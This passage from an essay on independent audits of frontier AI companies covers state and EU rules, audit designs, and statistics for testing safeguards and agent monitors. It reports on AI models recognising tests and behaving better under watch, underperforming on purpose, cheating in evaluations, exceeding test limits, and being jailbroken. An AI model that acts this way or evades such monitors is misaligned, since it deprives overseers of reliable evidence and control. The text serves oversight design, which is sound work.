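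Individual states have gone further. The lead sponsors of three state laws called the summer's break-ins by AI agents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Illinois has the clearest rule on outside review, SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, it will require developers of the most advanced AI with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent compliance audit every year and publish a summary (MINT Lab, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

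A compulsory audit is better than a voluntary one because a company cannot cancel it after a bad year. However, the developer hires the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the system that produced many false readings. The audit's reliability will depend largely on whether anyone checks the auditors. The law also requires only a compliance review, which would not test whether the safeguards work.

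The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leading policy research at OpenAI, endorsed the Illinois bill. In its framework for auditing AI companies, which has four levels of assurance, AVERI argues that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to non-public information. An Illinois audit based on documents the company selected would offer much less assurance than one in which the auditor could search the company's records.

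New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, but not to hire an outside auditor. It closely follows SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess the dangers of their models and the effectiveness of their safeguards. These disclosures can show which companies have evidence from outsiders, but neither law requires companies to obtain it.

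California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence in some lawsuits over harm. Each certifier would decide whether developers must provide evidence that their safeguards work. Developers could choose the most lenient certifier, as Countrywide seems to have done when it changed its banking regulator. The legal defence could also lead courts to accept a certificate without asking whether the safeguards work, much as American judges came to accept employers' grievance procedures.

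The version of AB 1405 that the California Assembly passed in 2025 would create a public register of AI auditors and restrict their conflicts of interest. It would not require any company to have an audit. The bill would complement a law like the one in Illinois, under which the company chooses the auditor.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring evidence about the danger itself. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models, and to give them adequate access, information and time. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one that it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

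Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the code does not define the "appropriate" access it calls for. They propose levels of access, and treat access to the model, information about it and time for testing as separate matters. At the lowest level, an evaluator can do little more than send the model questions and read its answers. At the highest, the evaluator can inspect the model's inner workings and the relevant company documents. A common scale would make it harder for a company to describe a week of asking questions as a full evaluation.

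| Rule | Status | Role of outsiders | Compliance review or evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Each company works with an auditor or evaluator | Either would do |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Annual audit with a public summary | Compliance review |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 2027 | No compulsory audit | Neither, only disclosure |
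| California SB 813 | Bill, as introduced in 2025 | Private organisations certify developers | Depends on the certifier |
| California AB 1405 | Bill, as the Assembly passed it in 2025 | Public register of auditors | Neither; regulates auditors |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but linked to the AI Act | Outsiders evaluate the most capable models | Evidence of danger, and to some extent of effect |

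Lawmakers have a reasonable case for beginning with compliance, because an auditor can already establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, whereas researchers disagree about how much those tests reveal. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to be sure test results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that evaluations become less accurate as they move from single models to groups of agents. A law that required proof of effectiveness now might produce confident reports backed by little evidence.

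A compliance audit is only as useful as the rules it checks, and in most of these schemes the company writes those rules itself. Illinois could ask auditors to report separately on how well the safeguards performed in any existing tests, and to state the limits of those tests. That would provide some evidence, though incomplete, of whether the safeguards work.

All these rules also face the problem of who should pay the auditors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are small and could become financially dependent on the companies they assess. An assessor's staff may also hope to work for an AI company later, or hold shares in one, which is quite likely if they used to work there. Banning companies from paying assessors directly would not remove either of these conflicts.

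Koivula and Tlaie suggest the German inspection system TÜV as a model. It began after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865 and more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. An association that insures boilers has a good reason to inspect them properly because it loses money when one explodes, but TÜV SÜD had no such stake in the Brumadinho dam.

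## What an evaluation of an AI safety programme would require

A compliance review would satisfy most of the laws and accords that call for outside review of AI companies. Researchers and an industry body have published more detailed designs for evaluations, which differ in how far they test whether a programme reduces harm.

### The published designs

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) has the reviewer first turn a company's loosely worded promises into controls that can be checked. For example, it turns a promise to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) accurate after release into five controls, including two named employees who watch over the safety case, a quarterly threat review and a meeting after each release. The reviewer marks each control as present or absent. A company could have all five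 and still have a safety case that is wrong. The paper leaves the adequacy of the framework to a separate kind of review.

One proposal describes three versions of a compliance review. In the minimal version, a Big Four accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and board minutes. The company publicly acknowledges that the review took place, but does not have to delay any action, whatever the result. In the intermediate version, an AI evaluation firm joins the accountants, and the reviewers also study internal procedures and interview staff. The company publishes the overall result and holds back certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. The comprehensive version adds specialist reviewers and technical records such as system logs, and the company publishes a summary report. The intermediate and comprehensive reviews would take place every 12 months.

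The minimal version would almost certainly have missed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, because nobody had noticed the gap and so it would not have been in the board minutes. A comprehensive review could have found it by checking whether the filters were on for every platform where the models ran.

If evaluators check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, the company also has a reason to promise little. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York's law, argues that such a system rewards companies for writing frameworks to avoid being found non-compliant.

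Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a broader audit. The auditor would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audit would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use. Four levels indicate how much confidence the conclusion deserves:

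| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor may miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Internal records, samples of logs, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
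| 3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, with several independent teams | Deception by methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A company can reach a high level and still be unsafe, since an auditor can be very confident that its safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures loose estimates. They recommend level 1 as a starting point for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become feasible in 2027 if investment began soon.

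METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic resembled level 2 in depth, but it measured the speed of research, not the company's safety practices. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a level 2 conclusion, in which the auditor has repeated the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. That is good evidence that the company followed the procedure, but not of how much harm the procedure prevents.

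The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members are AI developers, distinguishes between confirming a company's tests and running different ones. To confirm a test, an assessor may repeat it, ask whether it measures the right thing, or check that the company's conclusion follows from the results. For example, a biology test may measure general knowledge of microbes when the company needs to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Repeating that test would reproduce the mistake, but a different test might expose it.

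The Frontier Model Forum accepts that documents describing how safeguards should work may not show how they perform under stress, and that expert attackers may miss weaknesses that others find after release. However, its members are the companies that outsiders would assess, and it favours giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues want assessors to have much deeper access.

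| Published design | Is the programme well designed? | Do people follow it? | Does it reduce harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review (Homewood and colleagues) | Left to a separate review | Yes | No |
| Audit with four levels (Brundage and colleagues) | Partly, by comparison with standards | Yes, with more confidence at higher levels | Partly, through attacks on safeguards |
| Confirming a company's tests (Frontier Model Forum) | Yes, for the tests and the reasoning | Partly | Only as far as the company's own tests can show |
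| Running different tests (Frontier Model Forum) | Partly, by exposing gaps | No | Partly, through attacks on safeguards |

None of these designs centres on estimating how much harm would have occurred without the programme. An evaluator who wants to get closer to such an estimate has to choose a measure of effect for each part of the programme.

### A measure for each part of the programme

Capability tests work if they find the dangerous abilities that a model has. An evaluator can test the same model with other methods and more effort, and then calculate:

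share found = dangerous abilities the company's tests found ÷ dangerous abilities anyone found

The true share is probably lower, because there may be abilities that nobody found. Test conditions also matter. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An agent that will run code for days needs a test with the same tools and enough time, or it will look weaker than it is.

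A company could raise its score to 100 per cent by giving outsiders so little time that they find nothing to add. It could also give them a weaker model than the one it releases. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use.

One useful measure of safeguards against misuse is how long skilled attackers need to get past them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on many forbidden requests, after six hours of expert work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). An evaluator needs attack times for the version customers will use. The times should come from several teams, including those that gave up, because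 one team may be lucky. A company could hire weak attackers or fix only the exact trick they reported, so a new team should test the fix.

A company's monitoring of its own AI agents works if it catches harmful actions in time to stop them. Real actions that the monitor missed may never be discovered, so the evaluator has to plant some and check whether the monitor catches them in time. In METR's three-week tests of the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, only one or two people were needed to find new weaknesses, but finding weaknesses does not establish what share of harmful actions the monitoring catches.

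A company could raise its detection rate by setting the monitor to flag almost everything. Even if the monitor wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of ten million harmless actions a month, staff would receive 10,000 false alarms and might well overlook a genuine alert. The evaluator should test the monitor at its everyday settings, report its false alarms, and count a case as caught only if the action was stopped.

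Security staff can show their effect by stopping simulated thefts. With the company's permission, specialists could try to reach a dummy file protected like the model's weights. Some would start from outside the company and others with an ordinary employee's access. The evaluator would record the share of attempts that staff stopped and how long they took to notice each one. Homewood and colleagues mention that Anthropic holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, but this is weaker evidence than a failed theft. The evaluator should choose the targets so that the company cannot steer the specialists towards its best-defended systems.

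For incident reporting, an evaluator can measure how many incidents the company finds and how long staff take to discover each one and inform those affected. To find incidents the company missed, the evaluator must independently search a random sample of records and compare the results with the company's list. A company can make delays look shorter by measuring them from when staff open a case, or make incidents look rarer by defining them narrowly. Before the search, the evaluator should settle what counts as an incident and when the delay begins.

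Staff reporting channels are effective if employees who know of a breach use them and the company responds. An outsider could survey staff anonymously about the breaches they have seen and reported, and send in test reports as Soltes did with corporate hotlines. Even an anonymous survey may miss a lot. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons staff keep quiet, including fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements and a shared financial interest in releasing a model. Frightened staff file few reports, and a company could present the low number as a good sign. It could also close reports quickly without investigating them, so the evaluator should read a sample of closed cases.

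A release review is useful only if bad evidence can change the decision. To test this, the evaluator needs a complete list of proposed releases, including those the company abandoned, and the test results as the decision-makers saw them. The evaluator can then calculate what share of the releases that met the company's own conditions for delay were delayed. Such releases may be rare, so the evaluator could also put a disqualifying result into a practice file and observe whether the committee notices it. A company might loosen the threshold just before a real decision or leave a bad result out of the file, but dated copies of the threshold and the file would reveal this.

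Most of these measures test whether a barrier works but don't estimate how much harm the whole programme prevents. For frequent, minor violations, such as an agent opening files outside its permissions, a company could go further by introducing a new control to one team at a time, in random order. The same independent search should count violations in teams with and without the control, because a team with a better monitor will report more of its violations.

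### Catching 57 planted cases out of 60

Suppose an evaluator plants 60 cases of forbidden behaviour in the records that a company's monitor reads, and the monitor catches 57:

detection rate = 57 ÷ 60 = 95%

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the monitor's detection rate runs from about 86 to 99 per cent. If the company's agents attempted 1,000 such actions a year, the monitor would miss 50 at the central estimate, and between about 10 and 140 across the interval. Even if the monitor caught all 60 test cases, its true miss rate could still be near 5 per cent, by the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 cases without a miss.

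These figures assume that the cases are independent. If the evaluator writes six scenarios and makes ten versions of each, the monitor may catch all ten versions of a scenario or none. The evaluator then has something closer to 6 observations than 60, and a perfect score is much less impressive:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

The detection rate also applies only to behaviour like the planted cases. Suppose a third of real harmful actions are of a kind that nobody thought to plant, and the monitor catches 40 per cent of those. Its overall detection rate is:

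(2/3 × 95%) + (1/3 × 40%) ≈ 77%

Planting another thousand cases of the familiar kind would narrow the interval around 95 per cent but would not move the estimate closer to 77 per cent. More varied cases would help. The evaluator could base some on real incidents at several companies, ask people who did not build the monitor to write others, and hold some back for later tests. The cases may still miss kinds of harmful behaviour that none of these people imagined.

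### Models that recognise tests

Other tests put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and observe what it does. The result is misleading if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. In the simplest case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test:

misbehaviour seen in tests = true rate × share of tests the model does not recognise

A model that misbehaves 5 per cent of the time, except when it recognises that it is being tested, will misbehave in only 1 per cent of tests if it recognises 80 per cent of them (5% × 0.2). If the next model misbehaves in fewer tests, it may be better behaved or just better at recognising tests. Running more tests of the same kind cannot show which.

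A related problem is that a model might deliberately do badly on a capability test. In 2025, METR could still offer some reassurance about this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how it used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, although it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assumptions made METR more confident in the results. METR warned that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

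By February 2026 the problem had become more pressing. In another progress report, METR (2026) wrote that models' ability to tamper with evaluations was already a significant challenge for tests of how they tend to behave, and that capable models might also hold back in other tests. In an open statement that NPR quotes, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models have become so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how they act when they believe nobody is watching.

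Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is more hopeful. He told NPR he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue some long-term goal. He may be right, but any evidence from tests is weaker if the models recognised that they were being tested.

The 60 planted cases partly avoid this difficulty, because a record written in advance does not depend on how the monitored model behaves during the test. But if the monitor is itself an AI model, it may treat a planted record differently from a real one. An evaluator can check for this by mixing planted and real records and asking people and other models to tell them apart. If they do no better than chance, the evaluator can place more trust in the detection rate.

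### What to settle before the test

A company can usually find a reason to reinterpret a disappointing result. It may decide that the missed cases were unrealistic, or that 90 per cent was always good enough. To prevent this, the company and the evaluator should agree in writing beforehand on the claim being tested, the result that would refute it, the schedule and what happens after a failure.

Suppose the company claims that its monitor catches at least 95 per cent of a defined set of harmful actions. Both sides agree that the claim fails if the monitor catches fewer than 57 of 60 planted cases. The chance of passing depends on how good the monitor really is:

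| True detection rate | Chance of catching at least 57 of 60 |
|---|---|
| 98% | 97% |
| 95% | 65% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 80% | 0.1% |

This pass mark reliably rejects a poor monitor, but about a third of the time it also fails a monitor that exactly meets the claim. The company might reasonably object, and should do so before the test. The evaluator could reduce both kinds of error by using more cases.

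The schedule should limit how often the company can try again. A monitor with a true rate of 90 per cent has a 14 per cent chance of passing once, but if the company can take the test five times without improving the monitor, the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − (1 − 0.14)^5 ≈ 53%

Repeating the test after a real repair is sensible. The evaluator should use new cases each time and publish every attempt, so that readers can see how many failures came before the pass.

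An evaluation also needs to specify when its results stop being valid. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them are no longer true, for example because the company has changed the model or its safeguards. They propose periodic reviews, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automatic checks for things that change quickly.

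The action to take after a failure is the hardest term to agree on, because it can cost the company money. Homewood and colleagues offer three options: delay nothing, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. A proportionate rule for the monitor might bar agents from sensitive systems until the monitor passes a test on new cases. Without such a rule, managers would have to choose the penalty when a release might be only days away.

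Apollo Research has met one of these conditions at OpenAI. According to thezvi, Apollo's four claims were public near the start of its work, so neither side can easily change the question later. But the claim that strong tests do not bring out attempts to subvert control is hard to refute unless Apollo also defines "strong", sets the number of tests and decides whether a single attempt would be enough to refute it.

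### Leaks and accidents

Companies have good reason to worry about giving outsiders access to their secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The figure covers third parties in general, so it is weak evidence of how often reviewers cause such incidents.

Evaluators are also attractive targets for attackers. METR (2026) reports that the attackers who probed its systems in May seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to advanced models. During the same period, METR accidentally made a tool for querying one of its databases accessible through a public website. It believes nobody reached sensitive information, but a similar mistake by an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets could do a lot of damage.

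Outside tests can also cause harm directly. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. Such tests sometimes use models with weakened safeguards to measure what the models can do. An evaluator should therefore have to show that its test environment is secure before it receives such a model.

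A company can limit leaks with methods used in other industries, such as showing its most sensitive documents only in a guarded room, logging every file that a reviewer opens, and dividing the material so that no single reviewer sees all of it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their networks.

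These precautions work less well when the secret is also the evidence. A person familiar with earlier reviews told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. An evaluator can see this information in a guarded room, but the public still has to trust the evaluator's judgement of it. Keeping evaluators out would protect the secret slightly better, but the public would then have to trust the company instead.

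### The shortage of evaluators

There may be too few qualified people to do all this work. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, one of the best known, had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has since said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised.

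METR is far smaller than the companies it examines. It raised $71 million in commitments in six months, while OpenAI reportedly considered paying $5 billion, about 70 times as much, for Goodfire. METR's team at Anthropic has six people, compared with the company's roughly 50,000 contractors.

Money alone may not solve the problem. METR's $71 million would pay for 71 level 2 audits at $1 million each, far more than there are leading AI companies. That price is a minimum and METR has other work to pay for, but the comparison suggests that METR lacks people more than funds. Money may be a bigger obstacle for smaller evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is partly money and that evaluators need a viable business model.

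Protecting independence makes the shortage worse. METR does not accept donations from employees of leading AI companies, many of whom are wealthy and interested in the subject. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths with those they assess. Excluding everyone with past ties to an AI company might leave hardly anyone able to do the work.

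Some parts of an evaluation do not need a specialist in advanced AI. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms highly for compliance reviews but poorly for knowledge of AI, and AI evaluation firms the other way round. Accountants could check release records and incident lists, and security firms could attempt the simulated thefts. The few AI specialists could then concentrate on capabilities, safeguards and monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme, which would help companies and the public recognise competent newcomers.

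### Delay and false reassurance

A thorough evaluation takes time that a company preparing a release may not want to give. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its evaluation to fit the time available. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

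Evaluators can test security, incident reporting, staff channels and much of the monitoring at any time of year, without delaying a release. Only the tests of a new model and its safeguards have to wait until the model is nearly ready, and a company could set aside four weeks for them in its timetable. That would be a real disadvantage in a competitive market. Without those tests, the public would have to take the company's word that its final safeguards worked, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

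The most serious danger is that a poor evaluation makes people less careful. Homewood and colleagues warn that a mistaken approval could give everyone a false sense of security. The people living below the Brumadinho dam would have been safer if the dam had not been certified and that had led someone to act.

A weak evaluation could lead to more unsafe releases if the company relies on it instead of its own caution. Suppose a company is considering 20 doubtful releases, ten of which are unsafe. Without an outside evaluation, it holds back half of the 20 at random, so on average five unsafe releases go ahead. If an evaluator examines all 20 but recognises only three of the unsafe ones, and the company releases everything that passes, seven unsafe releases go ahead. The evaluator would have to recognise more than half of the unsafe releases for fewer to go ahead than without the evaluation.

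An outside check on the evaluators would reduce this risk. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Reports could also answer the questions about design, adherence and effect separately, with no overall grade. Readers might then learn that a company followed its framework and that its monitor caught 57 of 60 planted cases, but that nobody had tested its security against a disloyal employee.
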